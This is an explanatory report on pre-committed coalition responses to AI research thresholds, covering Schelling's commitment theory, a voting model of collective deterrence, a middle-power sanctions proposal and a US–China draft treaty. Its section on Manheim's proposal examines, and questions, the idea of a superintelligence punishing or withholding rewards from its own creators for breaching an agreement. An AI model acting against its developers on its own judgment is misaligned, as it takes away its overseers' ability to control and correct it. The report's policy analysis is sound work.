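# Pre-committed joint responses to AI research thresholds, and whether they can be believed

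## How threshold commitments work and why they are doubted

A threshold commitment is a promise, made in advance, to respond in a stated way if someone crosses a stated line. Military alliances rest on such promises, and so do many sanctions regimes. Several recent proposals would extend them to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A group of states or companies would agree which AI capabilities or kinds of research are off limits, set the consequences for crossing each line, and undertake to impose them together. If the commitment works, nobody crosses the line and the group never has to respond. But it works only if rivals and the group's own members believe it, and both have reasons to doubt it.

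Interest in the idea comes from the stakes people attach to the technology. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Some writers claim that the first state to own such systems would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that such a lead is technically possible. Other governments may fear it anyway, which would give them a motive to stop the research early.

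A Norwegian directive of June 1949 is an unusually complete example of a threshold commitment, though from another field. The threshold was an armed attack on Norway. The matched response, the measure named in advance, was mobilisation and continued resistance, even under threat of bombing. A trigger rule settles who decides that a threshold has been crossed and whether the response then follows automatically. Here, it required officers to mobilise whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. The economist Thomas Schelling cites the directive in a footnote to *The Art of Commitment*, a 1966 chapter on how states make threats believable. He thought its purpose was mainly internal discipline and morale, but that its possible value as a deterrent was worth considering.

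Commitments of this kind have five parts: a threshold (a "red line" in most public debate), a means of detecting that someone has crossed it, a matched response, a trigger rule, and a division of costs among those who respond. Detection and the division of costs are hard for AI. They were easy for Norway because an invasion is hard to miss and the directive bound only Norway's own officers, so there were no costs to divide among several states. The states or companies that make the commitment together form a coalition, and each member is a signatory. The target is the state or company whose research they want to deter. A breach is any crossing of the threshold, whether by an outsider or a signatory.

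Real commitments often leave some parts vague. On 22 October 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, and would answer with a "full retaliatory response" on the Soviet Union. The threshold was clear and the response drastic, but nobody outside the White House could know exactly what "full" meant, and the only trigger rule was the President's word. Schelling observed that the threat fit poorly with Kennedy's own policy of proportioning the response to the provocation. He still found it "not entirely incredible", partly because publicly threatening such retaliation makes it somewhat more likely.

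### Capability thresholds and research thresholds

An AI threshold can refer to what a system can do or to what its developers are doing. A system crosses a capability threshold when tests show that it can do something specific, such as break into protected computer networks unaided, regardless of how it was built. Developers cross a research threshold when they take a certain step, such as starting a training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a set size or handing AI research over to AI systems, regardless of what the resulting system can do.

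Capability thresholds are closely tied to the harm that a coalition fears, but outsiders can hardly observe whether a system has crossed one. Someone has to get access to the system and test it, and a test that fails to find a capability is weak evidence of its absence, since a better tester might have found it. Patell and Guest divide verification into two tasks. A worried state has to satisfy itself that the systems it knows about lack the dangerous capability and that there are no systems it does not know about. They regard both tasks as difficult, especially because developers want to keep their methods secret from rivals.

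Thresholds are also hard to define. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written in 2025 by members of its council on the future of AI, covers limits on how AI systems behave, which are closely related to capability thresholds. It lists three properties of a usable line: the forbidden thing is well defined and measurable, a violation is plainly unacceptable, and the line applies equally everywhere. Some of the council's own candidates lack the first property. For example, a ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction requires a definition of effective advice, but what counts as effective depends on what the user intends and already knows.

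Research thresholds are easier to see, at least when they concern the size of a training run. A very large run needs a data centre, and a data centre needs chips, land and a great deal of electricity, all of which inspectors can look for. Even so, Patell and Guest expect that ruling out secret data centres might require rather invasive tracking of computing power. The automation of research leaves inspectors much less to look for, because it can happen on machines a company already owns and looks like any other software work from outside.

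Research thresholds are easier to observe than capability thresholds, but they track the danger less closely. A limit on the size of training runs will catch some large runs that produce nothing harmful and miss a small run that uses a better method. However, research thresholds allow an earlier response. When a developer crosses one, the dangerous system may not exist yet and a quick response may still prevent it, whereas by the time a test shows that a developer has crossed a capability threshold, the system already exists. This difference in timing matters a good deal for whether anyone will believe the threatened response.

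Either kind of threshold is easy to erode if the activity it covers proceeds gradually. Schelling describes a child who has been told not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and he never does anything very different from what his parents have just let pass. A developer could likewise enlarge its training runs gradually or hand research tasks to AI one at a time. An agreement proposed for middle powers (states with economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI) attaches a separate penalty to each of several thresholds, which at least creates more points at which somebody has to object. Precise thresholds also help. In laboratory games, groups avoid a danger point far more reliably when they know exactly where it is.

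### The commitment problem

Suppose the target has crossed the threshold. Responding will harm the signatories through lost trade or retaliation by the target, and the benefits are less certain. If the breach was a completed training run, the model already exists, and there may be copies elsewhere. A government that reconsiders at that point may well decide that not responding would do it less harm. The target can predict this, so the threat fails to deter it. The coalition would benefit if its response were certain, even though its members may prefer not to respond after a breach.

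This problem affects some threats more than others. Schelling wrote that nobody doubts federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt American troops would defend France. People readily believe that a country will fight for its own territory, but when it threatens to accept losses over something abroad, everyone expects it to reconsider. It therefore has to make some deliberate arrangement that makes the threat believable. A threat to penalize a training run in another country is plainly of this second kind.

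The breach also changes what the threat has to accomplish. Deterrence means keeping someone from starting. Making someone act, or undo what they have done, is harder, and Schelling coined the word "compellence" for it. A deterrent threat can stand for years and be far out of proportion to what it protects, because if it works, it is never carried out. A coalition that wants a finished model deleted or a project closed has to start hurting the target and continue until the target gives way. It therefore needs a deadline, a statement of how much the target must undo, and a penalty that its own members can bear for as long as the pressure takes. This is a strong argument for thresholds that come early, before there is anything to undo.

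After a threshold is crossed, a government still has one reason to respond, which is that if it lets the crossing pass, it will have trouble convincing anyone that it will respond to the next. Schelling thought this linked American commitments in Berlin, Formosa and elsewhere, because the United States had to react in one place for the Soviet Union to believe it would react in another. A coalition that sets several successive thresholds can have the same motive, since carrying out the first penalty makes the later ones more credible. But it can't extend this to an unlimited number of thresholds, just as Schelling thought Congress would devalue its solemn resolutions by passing one for every small piece of the world.

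The reputational motive also weakens as the stakes rise, so it is weakest where a coalition would most want it. States hold each other to their word largely because they expect to deal with each other again, and Patell and Guest argue that a state with a decisive advantage might no longer face that constraint at all. They are writing about a leading state's promise not to abuse its power, but the argument also applies to threshold commitments. At the last threshold before such an advantage, the signatories have no later threshold to protect, and the target has little reason to worry about its reputation.

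### Giving up discretion, tying hands and sinking costs

The most direct remedy is to remove the choice. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees the fire must plan for opponents who can only fight. Schelling found the same logic in the American army in Europe. When the administration asked Congress for authority to station divisions there in peacetime, it said explicitly that their purpose was to leave Moscow in no doubt that any attack would automatically involve the United States, not to defend against a superior Soviet army. The 7,000 American soldiers in Berlin could not have held the city, but he wrote that they could die in a manner that guaranteed the conflict would not stop there.

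Loopholes undermine a commitment. The Western commitment to West Berlin covered a clearly defined area where troops were stationed, but the commitment to the city as a whole was ambiguous. When the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments interpreted their obligation as not requiring force. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably counted on that, since anyone who can choose between a strict and a lenient reading will be tempted to choose the lenient one. An AI agreement that defined "training run" loosely would likewise let its signatories interpret their obligations leniently and avoid acting.

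The nearest equivalent to a burned bridge here may be a law in each member state under which sanctions begin when an inspectorate reports a breach and end only when the legislature votes to end them. Schelling quotes the legal scholar Roger Fisher on a similar idea for disarmament, in which each government would write the international obligation into its domestic law and enforce it against itself. The Norwegian directive works this way. Schelling adds that such devices can be quite dangerous. An arrangement that nobody can stop will also run when the report of a breach is wrong.

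A government can make a commitment more believable while remaining free to break it. The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of doing this. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty for failing to follow through, typically the anger of voters who heard the promise. They sink costs when they spend heavily upfront, for example on mobilising troops, whatever happens later. Tying hands alters the later decision, whereas a pure sunk cost is only evidence that the government cares, since one that didn't would be unlikely to have spent the money.

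In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send it and then fail to respond when challenged. They also do better on average by tying their hands, even though being able to do so raises the risk of war as judged beforehand. Fearon was puzzled that the logic ruling out bluffs in the model does not seem to hold in every real case. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) offered a partial answer. Mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, because the state pays for it whether or not it fights and is more likely to win if it does. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. A target can therefore reasonably wonder whether an expensive display of resolve is a bluff.

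Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats such institutions as possible examples of either mechanism, binding their members or serving as a costly signal from them. For AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives public commitments to test and evaluate models as an example of tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as an example of sunk costs. It also lists reducible costs, which a state pays at the start and can partly recover later. The standard example, which Patell and Guest take from the political scientist Kai Quek, is a government that builds bomb shelters, which cost money up front but reduce the harm it would suffer in a war. Reducible costs look like the most promising kind of signal for a sanctions coalition, because a signatory that has already found other suppliers for what the target sells has spent money and would also lose less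 by carrying out its threat.

Tying hands through public opinion seems less reliable. Voters may punish a leader who abandons an ally under attack, but it is much less clear that they would punish one who declined to start a trade war over a computation in a foreign data centre. Patell and Guest similarly doubt whether Americans would punish their leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries.

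A threat offers its target a choice only if complying is tolerable. "One more step and I shoot" does not deter someone who expects to be shot even if they stand still. The commitment therefore also needs a promise that a target which stays below the threshold will not be punished or exploited, and Schelling insists that this assurance has to be as believable as the threat. In AI, the assurance may be harder to make believable than the threat, because a state that halts its research must trust that the signatories will not carry on with theirs. Patell and Guest show why the usual signals of good intentions are unreliable here. A state heading for a decisive advantage wants to calm its rivals whether its intentions are good or bad. A state with bad intentions has more to gain from calming them, so it will accept any sunk cost that an honest state would. Only costs imposed if a state misuses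 its advantage can distinguish the two, and these would have to exceed what a decisive advantage is worth.

### What a coalition adds

A state that threatens a response alone has to overcome its own reluctance. A coalition member also has to reckon with the reluctance of the others, because all members benefit if the target backs down, but each bears the burden of its own part in the pressure. Suppose four signatories each value success at 20 units, and one member's participation raises the chance of success by ten percentage points but takes 4 units from that member. Its participation is worth 8 units to the four together, more than the 4 it gives up, but only 2 to the member itself. It would therefore rather stay out and let the other three carry on, and they are in the same position.

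A signatory defects when it fails to carry out its share of the response or leaves the coalition. The target can encourage defection by aiming its retaliation at the member with the most to lose, or by offering that member a private settlement. The division of costs is therefore one of the five parts of the commitment, because a response whose burden falls on one exporter will look doubtful to everyone who knows which exporter it is.

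How likely must a response be? Torgeir Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, gives a simple condition. He works at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and writes about states that would own a deterrent weapon jointly, which no states do at present. Let B be what the target gains from a breach that goes unanswered, C what it loses if the coalition answers, and R the chance of response. On average a breach is then worth

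(1 − R) × B − R × C

to the target, and staying below the threshold is worth nothing. The threat deters when the first quantity is not above zero, which means when R is at least B/(B + C). If the gain and the loss are equal, an even chance of response is enough. If the gain is three times the loss, the chance has to be 0.75.

The formula makes the generous assumption that a response takes the gain away. That may be true of a military attack that the defenders repel, but it is not obviously true of a sanction that arrives after a model has been trained. If the target keeps B and also suffers C, the required chance becomes B/C, and a penalty smaller than the gain deters nobody, even when it is certain. A coalition therefore has to ask whether any matched response would deprive the target of what it gained.

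Aambø focuses mainly on the trigger rule, which he models as a vote. Each member receives its own indication of whether a breach has occurred. The probability that it votes to respond is p after a real breach and a smaller q when there has been none. The coalition responds if the votes in favour, which may be weighted, reach a fixed number. A stricter rule makes false alarms less likely, but it also makes the coalition less likely to respond to a real breach. For a four-member coalition, he compared seven ways of weighting the votes across fourteen combinations of p and q. The weightings included equal votes, control by one member, and extra weight for a state on the frontier.

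Equal votes usually did best. Aambø scores each rule by the probability that it ranks a real attack above a false one, where guessing scores 0.5. Equal votes averaged 0.932, and control by a single member averaged 0.719, the lowest of the seven. Single-member control scored below guessing when that member was the worst judge of the four. An unequal scheme did better in one setting, where the better-informed members also had the heavier votes, so equal votes mainly guard against giving weight to the wrong state. Under the equal scheme, requiring two of four votes worked best. Aambø calls this majority rule, although he defines a majority as more than half. Leaving out one combination in which the members were almost guessing, it gave an average chance of response of 0.92 and a false-alarm chance of 0.12. He offers these results as an illustration and claims no general proof.

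A worked example shows the trade-off. It puts round numbers into Aambø's formulas, but the arithmetic is not his. Four members have equal votes, and each votes to respond with probability 0.8 after a real breach and 0.1 when there was no breach. The last column gives the largest prize at which each rule still deters a breach, found by rearranging the deterrence condition.

| Votes required | Chance of response | False-alarm chance | Largest prize deterred |
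|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 624 × C |
| 2 of 4 | 0.973 | 0.052 | 36 × C |
| 3 of 4 | 0.819 | 0.004 | 4.5 × C |
| 4 of 4 | 0.410 | 0.0001 | 0.7 × C |

Sovereign states tend to prefer unanimity, but it is the voting rule that deters breaches least. If four members are each 80 per cent reliable, all four will vote for a response only 41 per cent of the time, which does not deter even a breach whose gain equals the penalty.

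As the prize B grows, the required chance of a response rises, so the coalition needs a looser voting rule, which punishes innocent targets more often. If B is three times C, the required chance is 0.75, and the coalition can require three votes and have a false alarm in fewer than one quiet case in two hundred. At 19 times C, the required chance is 0.95. The coalition must then act on two votes, and false alarms occur in about one quiet case in nineteen. At 99 times C, the required chance is 0.99, so any single member must be able to trigger the response, and false alarms occur in more than a third of quiet cases. Beyond 624 times C, no voting rule works. If a decisive advantage is possible and worth close to what its proponents claim, changing the voting rule will not be enough, and the coalition will have to raise the penalty or find a response that takes the prize away.

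False alarms also weaken deterrence directly, which the basic condition leaves out. A target that expects some wrongful penalties has less to gain from good behaviour. If F is the chance of a false alarm, the largest prize for which a breach can still be deterred becomes (R − F)/(1 − R) times C. This lowers the limit for the one-vote rule from 624 to 409 times C, but hardly changes it for the stricter rules. This is the problem of assurance again, because if the target expects the same penalty whether it obeys or not, no chance of response is high enough to deter it.

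Aambø assumes that the members' indications are independent, which favors the coalition. He admits that independence is highly unlikely, because allies share intelligence and talk to each other. Dependence can remove the benefit of voting entirely. If all four members in the example rely on one source and vote alike, every voting rule gives the same 0.8 and 0.1 as a single member would, and the largest prize deterred is four times C. Few outsiders will have their own information about a foreign AI laboratory, so several governments may well rely on the same report.

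He also assumes that members vote truthfully, without considering their own advantage. In his model p combines a member's judgement of the facts with its willingness to act, so reluctance to act would appear as a lower p. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the two-vote rule's chance of producing a response falls from 0.97 to 0.82, and the largest prize it can deter drops from 36 times C to less than five times C. Even these lower figures may overstate how reliably a sanctions coalition would respond. When states own a weapon together, the vote settles the matter, but with export bans and tariffs each government must still impose its own after the vote, and a signatory can vote in favour and then fail to act.

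## A middle-power agreement with a penalty for each threshold

Signatories are probably least likely to carry out a response they voted for when they depend on the country it targets. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a late-2025 proposal by a group of AI safety advocates, describes a commitment meant to hold even against the United States and China. Middle powers would agree in advance on a penalty for each threshold of dangerous AI research and impose the penalties together. The aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks.

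Gabriel Alfour and Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI are among the authors. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes the work to ControlAI and Conjecture, another AI safety organisation. He thinks the plan is unworkable but calls it an "admirably honest" account of what it would take for middle powers to stop the research.

The proposal assumes that both superpowers are racing towards superintelligence and so won't help at first. Middle powers can't win that race. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025, while scattered national projects elsewhere run to the low billions. An earlier paper by the same group as the proposal, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, concluded that middle powers acting alone are also largely unable to make a superpower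 stop. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but the superpowers would probably have their own supply within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the paper considered such a threat very shaky, because the threshold would be vague and there would be no smaller steps before a nuclear strike.

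The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes it wins the AI race. The superpower would have to win, keep control of what it builds, avoid a ruinous war on the way, and then respect its ally's sovereignty. If each of these had an independent 70 per cent chance, the chance of all four would be about one in four. The percentages are only illustrative, but an alliance that looks safe could still be likely to fail, which is why a government might consider a risky coalition instead.

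### The thresholds and the ladder of penalties

The agreement sets research thresholds, with penalties that rise as a state or company pursues increasingly dangerous AI research outside a system of international verification. For example, a developer might first exceed a limit on the size of training runs, then hand part of its research to AI, then nearly all of it, and each step would bring a heavier penalty than the last. The proposal leaves the design of the verification system to others and suggests articles IV to IX of a draft treaty, published in November 2025, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) outlines in its *Summary*. Those articles restrict training and research.

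The paper focuses on AI research on the grounds that a developer that automates every important bottleneck in it gains a lead that can only grow, until it amounts to a decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons allowed a stable balance because each side could destroy the other, but the paper predicts no such balance here. The claim that the lead can only grow is a strong one, since an automated laboratory still needs chips and electricity, and rivals may steal its methods. But if the claim is right, the last useful threshold comes before full automation, and automation is the kind of research that outsiders are least able to see.

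Some restrictions start before anyone crosses a threshold. Members would control exports of AI-related hardware and software to all non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents, since both restrict members' trade in sensitive goods. In Schelling's terms, these restrictions are compellence, because an outsider has to join and accept inspection to end the pressure. Since an outsider is already penalized for not joining, only the additional penalty for the next breach deters it from committing that breach.

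The first penalty for a breach is stricter export controls. These may be the most useful penalty, because they can take away some of what the breach would gain. A developer that can't get chips can't do the large training run, whereas a fine or a tariff only makes the run more expensive. The effect is temporary, though, if the superpowers can build their own chip supply chains within a few years, and imposing the controls gives the target a reason to build its supply chain faster.

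The next penalty is targeted sanctions, which governments typically use to freeze the assets of named companies and people or to forbid business with them. Most members would lose little by imposing them, so the threat is believable, but a superpower that regards its leading laboratory as a strategic asset can replace the money the laboratory loses.

Broad embargoes stop trade across whole sectors. The division of costs among members becomes important at this stage, because one member may sell a tenth of its exports to the target while another sells half. The next step, full economic isolation, cuts off nearly all remaining commerce. This is the heaviest economic penalty, but it also hurts the signatories most, so the target has the most reason to doubt that they will impose it. Once it is in place, the coalition has no further economic penalty for the next breach.

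Beyond isolation, the proposed agreement would have members recognise "egregiously dangerous" AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. In extreme cases, a member could then claim a right of self-defence. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", but a training run is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. Article XII of the draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also relies on Article 51, and argues that the speed and scale of the danger from superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. Agreement among members might make such a claim more respectable, but it would not bind a superpower that had never signed.

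This last measure is also a different kind of commitment. All members undertake to impose the economic penalties, whereas the agreement would permit self-defence without requiring it. A target would have to guess which member, if any, would use the permission and what counts as egregious. The authors had objected to nuclear threats by single states because their thresholds would be vague. The economic steps answer that objection by giving the coalition something to do before the final step, but the final step is still vague.

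### Why the agreement waits for a fifth of the world

No obligations apply until the signatories account for at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. A small group that began sanctions at once would suffer retaliation without much influence on the target. The 20 per cent rule lets a government sign early and show others that it is willing, with no obligations until enough of them have joined. The figure is meant to be high enough to put real pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without a superpower signing.

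The two conditions require different kinds of members. By rough arithmetic, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan together produce about a quarter of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's people. India alone would add more than a sixth of the world's population. A coalition of rich countries therefore cannot start the agreement without India or several other populous developing countries. Including them would probably help the agreement's legitimacy, but it would also make it harder to settle who pays for what, because the members would have very different incomes and trading partners.

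Neither condition measures how much the coalition could hurt an AI programme. A coalition could meet both without Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea, and would then have little control over the supply of chips. Economies producing up to four-fifths of world output, including the target's own, would also be outside the coalition, and the target can redirect much of its trade to the others. A third condition, based on the signatories' share of advanced chipmaking, would track the coalition's leverage better, but the target would then know exactly which two or three governments it had to keep out.

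The paper expresses the hope that signing will not antagonise the superpowers before the agreement takes effect, which seems optimistic. A government that expects to be the target can track the signatures, and it is easier to talk a state out of signing than to make it leave later. If the coalition stands at 19 per cent, one more signature brings the penalties into force, and the next state considering signing should expect a good deal of pressure from Washington or Beijing.

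If the coalition does get started, the authors expect each new member to make the trade restrictions more painful for those outside and membership more attractive. Eventually a superpower might join to cut off its rival, and the last holdout would then be isolated from nearly everyone. The first superpower to join would have to stop its own research and trust that the coalition can stop the other one. Amadori himself thinks that states without assurance that an adversary is not building superintelligence will go to war over it. Verification therefore has to work before the superpowers have a reason to switch from racing to joining.

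### Escalation in unison

The agreement's central rule is "escalation in unison". The agreement lists each threshold with its countermeasure, and when someone crosses a threshold, all members apply the countermeasure at the same time.

One purpose of setting penalties in advance is to make the response predictable. The target can look up the penalty for each step, and members don't have to negotiate their contributions during a crisis. The agreement should also make members less tempted to wait and see what others do. If twenty governments decide separately and each waits for a larger neighbour to act, a breach can go unanswered even though all twenty would have preferred a joint response.

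Each government must still decide whether to act. If each of twenty governments has an independent 95 per cent chance of carrying out a penalty, the chance that all twenty do so is about 36 per cent. Deterrence could survive this, because a response by eighteen may hurt the target nearly as much as a response by twenty. But the response would not be unanimous, and the target would learn which two governments held back. Some members would also have to agree among themselves first. European Union sanctions, for example, normally need the consent of every member government.

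The other purpose is to spread retaliation over the whole coalition. If one country imposes an embargo, the target knows whom to blame. Having all members act on the same day under the same treaty is meant to make any retaliation fall on all of them.

Members that impose penalties together share the blame for them, but the target can still aim its retaliation at the member most likely to give way.

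### What happens when the target picks one member

This choice matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers, not taken from the paper, shows. Six states have joined the coalition. Each values its membership at 15 units, net of what the penalties cost its own economy. The target can inflict losses of 60 units in total and will stop hurting any member that leaves. The coalition is worth 90 units to its members together, so it would be worth keeping even if the target inflicted all 60.

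If the target spreads its retaliation evenly, each member loses 10, which is less than 15, and all six stay. If it aims everything at one member, that member loses 60 and leaves. Any loss above 15 is enough to make a member leave, so the target could instead aim 20 at each of three members and drive out all three. The target may not have to retaliate at all, since a believable private warning would be enough.

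Suppose now that the members compensate whichever of them the target hits. The victim loses 60, receives 10 from each of the other five, and is left with a loss of 10. The effect is the same as if the target had spread its retaliation evenly, and everyone stays. But the result depends on how many members pay:

| Who bears the 60 units | Loss for each of them | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 10 | Stay |
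| Five, after one refuses | 12 | Stay |
| Four, after two refuse | 15 | Indifferent |
| Three, after three refuse | 20 | Leave |

A member is tempted to refuse because it would save 10 units, and the other five would still prefer to stay in the coalition, paying 12 each. If a third member refuses, the coalition ends.

The network effect that the proposal relies on could make this worse. Suppose membership is worth 2.5 units to each member for every state in the coalition, which again gives 15 when there are six. When one leaves, the value to each remaining member falls to 12.5, just above its burden of 12. When a second leaves, the value falls to 10 and the burden rises to 15. Two departures are now enough to break up the coalition, even if every remaining state bears its full share.

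A promise of compensation therefore has to be believable too, and the simplest way to make it so is to collect the money first. If each of the six members paid 10 units into a common fund on joining, the fund would cover the whole 60, and no member would have to decide under pressure whether to help. The fund would need refilling if the target could retaliate again the following year. The European Union's anti-coercion instrument instead allows joint countermeasures when an outside state puts economic pressure on one member.

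Money also can't make up for every loss. A fund can pay farmers for a lost export market, but it can't replace American troops or intelligence for a state that relies on them for its defence. For such a state, the part of the 60 in the example that matters is the part no other member can compensate for.

### What the critics say

A critic raised a practical version of the same problem in an online discussion of the proposal. The critic said the authors assume that members will absorb retaliation together, but the United States has many ways to press governments one by one and can make leaving early attractive. The critic added that China has its own methods. One of the authors called this a good point, admitted that they had not had time to address it in the first version, and suggested that very heavy penalties for leaving the agreement might help.

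Leicht makes a broader version of the objection. He thinks the strategy would commit middle powers fully, with no way to back out, while greatly rewarding any that defected. In his view, these governments are already overextended and have no capacity to spare for a global mission, least of all one directed against an ally. He notes that even the European Union's AI rules are vulnerable, because American developers can ask their government for help whenever a provision becomes too burdensome.

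An offer of new benefits, as well as relief from punishment, could lead a coalition member to defect. Forethought, a research group, starts from the same fear of being left behind but gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It argues that the United States needs them to beat China, so they should help it and bargain for what they want in return. If Washington accepted this argument, it could offer a member such a bargain in exchange for leaving the coalition. In the example, an offer worth 16 units to one state would be enough to make it leave. Compensation would not keep that state in the coalition, because it would have suffered no loss.

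The author's main answer was that the coalition needs governments that are deeply convinced of the danger. Some might be convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone, and others that it could leave the United States or China permanently in charge of the world. An official who thinks even the best outcome of the race is the effective end of his own state will be hard to buy off. In the example, conviction raises the value of membership from 15 to more than 60, and the target can't drive anyone out with its available means. The arrangement would therefore depend on the beliefs of a few governments, and those beliefs would have to survive elections.

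Leicht's main disagreement with the authors is about national interests. He thinks the plan would have states sacrifice theirs for a greater good, while the authors think that preventing superintelligence is in the national interest of most middle powers. A government that refuses is mistaken about its own interests if the authors are right about the danger, and better information might correct the mistake. But if Leicht is right about how governments see their interests today, no clause in the agreement will overcome that view.

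Another participant in the discussion thought that some governments would look for security on their own. Joining a coalition with security commitments means giving up some sovereignty, so a state that worries most about sovereignty might prefer to build weapons of mass destruction and threaten to use them. This seems most likely where leaders fear domination by a superpower more than losing control of the AI.

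### Leaders who expect to win soon

The critic also objected that American or Chinese leaders who believe superintelligence is two to five years away will accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. Suppose isolation cost the target 5 per cent of its annual output for as long as it lasted. A leader who expected success in two years would expect to lose a tenth of one year's output, and one who expected it in five years would expect to lose a quarter. The same sanctions therefore deter less when superintelligence seems closer, even if nobody doubts that the coalition will impose them.

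The proposal largely concedes this, stating that once superpowers believe superintelligence is within reach, even comprehensive economic isolation may not be enough. In the discussion, one author replied that this was why the proposal included the more extreme measures, and that they would be surprised if a coalition formed quickly enough to avoid carrying out any of its penalties. The author added that if time was short, economic measures might at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent, which the author thought had a good chance of working.

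This gives the ladder a rather different purpose, since a coalition that expects to use its penalties must be able to sustain them. The economic steps would then serve mainly to gain time, and export controls on chips seem more useful for that than the later steps because they slow the research directly. Whether military deterrence would work is harder to assess. An earlier paper by the same authors was pessimistic about nuclear threats by individual states, and a coalition would also have to decide who fires.

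Starting early would help with most of this. While superintelligence still looks distant, a superpower has less to gain by enduring sanctions, so milder penalties might be enough to deter it. But governments also have less reason to join at that stage, because the danger looks distant to them too.

The target's own beliefs also matter, and ControlAI is trying to change them directly. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If leaders in Washington and Beijing agreed, they would no longer see superintelligence as a prize, and the penalties would hardly be needed. Amadori reports that ControlAI is setting up volunteer groups around the United States to brief federal representatives on the risk of extinction. He also mentions a cross-party group of more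 than 70 British politicians who want their prime minister to lead an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence. He has described a smaller role for other countries too, in which they start the push for an agreement and the United States later takes over the negotiations.

### Punishing those who leave or cheat

Heavy penalties for defectors are the only new mechanism the authors have suggested for holding the coalition together. In the six-member example, a member that bears the full 60 units without help is 45 units worse off than if the coalition had never existed. To keep it in, the others would have to threaten a penalty of more than 45 units for leaving. They would be threatening an ally for giving in to pressure they had declined to share.

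A much smaller penalty works if the coalition applies it to members that refuse to pay compensation. Refusing saves a member 10 units when everyone else pays and 12 when one other member has already refused, so a penalty slightly above 12 would remove the temptation in both cases. When everyone pays, the victim's loss falls to 10 and it has no reason to leave. The coalition could also collect the penalty in advance as a deposit that members forfeit if they refuse, so nobody would have to start a trade war to enforce it.

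The kind of penalty also affects who will sign. Suppose each of the six members is equally likely to be the victim. With compensation, each is certain to lose 10. Without compensation, and with a penalty heavy enough to stop anyone from leaving, the average loss is still 10, but one member loses 60. A cautious government would accept the first arrangement and might well refuse the second. Very heavy penalties for leaving, without compensation, could therefore keep the coalition below 20 per cent.

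Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, also wants to punish defectors, meaning those who break an agreement by building superintelligence (a breach, in this report's terms). He proposes that people publicly and widely endorse the principle that such treachery is unacceptable and that whoever profits from it should lose more than they gained. He says this would need no new enforcement mechanism, because the superintelligence itself would punish the defectors.

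He argues that a developer should expect to lose by secretly breaking the agreement, whether or not the resulting system is reasonably well aligned with human values. An aligned system would understand treachery and unfairness, and would probably have learned of the principle from its training data, so it could withhold rewards from its creators or punish them. If the system is not aligned, its creators can't trust it, so building it was foolish in any case.

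Because the punishment is uncertain, it has to exceed the gain. If the developer sees a one-in-four chance that its system will enforce the agreement, the punishment has to be at least four times the gain, leaving aside the danger of a misaligned system. Manheim does not make this calculation, but it fits his claim that a proportionate punishment is too small.

If it worked, the idea would help where sanctions are weakest. A coalition of states can't do much to a rival that already has a decisive advantage, but the system that provides the advantage could take it away. The idea also needs less agreement among states than sanctions do, since Manheim only requires that cheaters worry about what their system has learned.

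But the threat works only if the system is aligned well enough to care about a broken treaty and independent enough to act against the people who built it. Developers have good reason to aim for a system that obeys them. Manheim answers that a system with no regard for broadly endorsed norms would be untrustworthy and disastrous for its own creators. That answer makes an assumption about how obedience and good values go together, which a developer confident in its own control methods would reject. The system would also need a reason to punish its creators. Once it exists, punishment can no longer prevent the breach, so it would have to value carrying out such threats for their own sake, or expect later agreements to depend on it. Manheim claims only that the principle would shift incentives at least marginally away from the most dangerous outcomes, not that it is sufficient for safety.

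## A draft treaty led by the United States and China

The middle-power plan tries to force the United States and China into an agreement from outside. It borrows its verification articles from a draft treaty that would have both countries as founders. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the treaty's fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, for MIRI's technical governance team in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They do not expect anyone to sign it soon, and they doubt that partial measures would achieve much. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, someone in another country might catch up in a couple of years.

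An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and MIRI acknowledges that they may remain the only ones. The Council needs consensus for every positive decision. A technical body under a Director-General registers chips and reviews training runs, and either Council member can veto its decisions. The Director-General can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

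### Limits on training and chips

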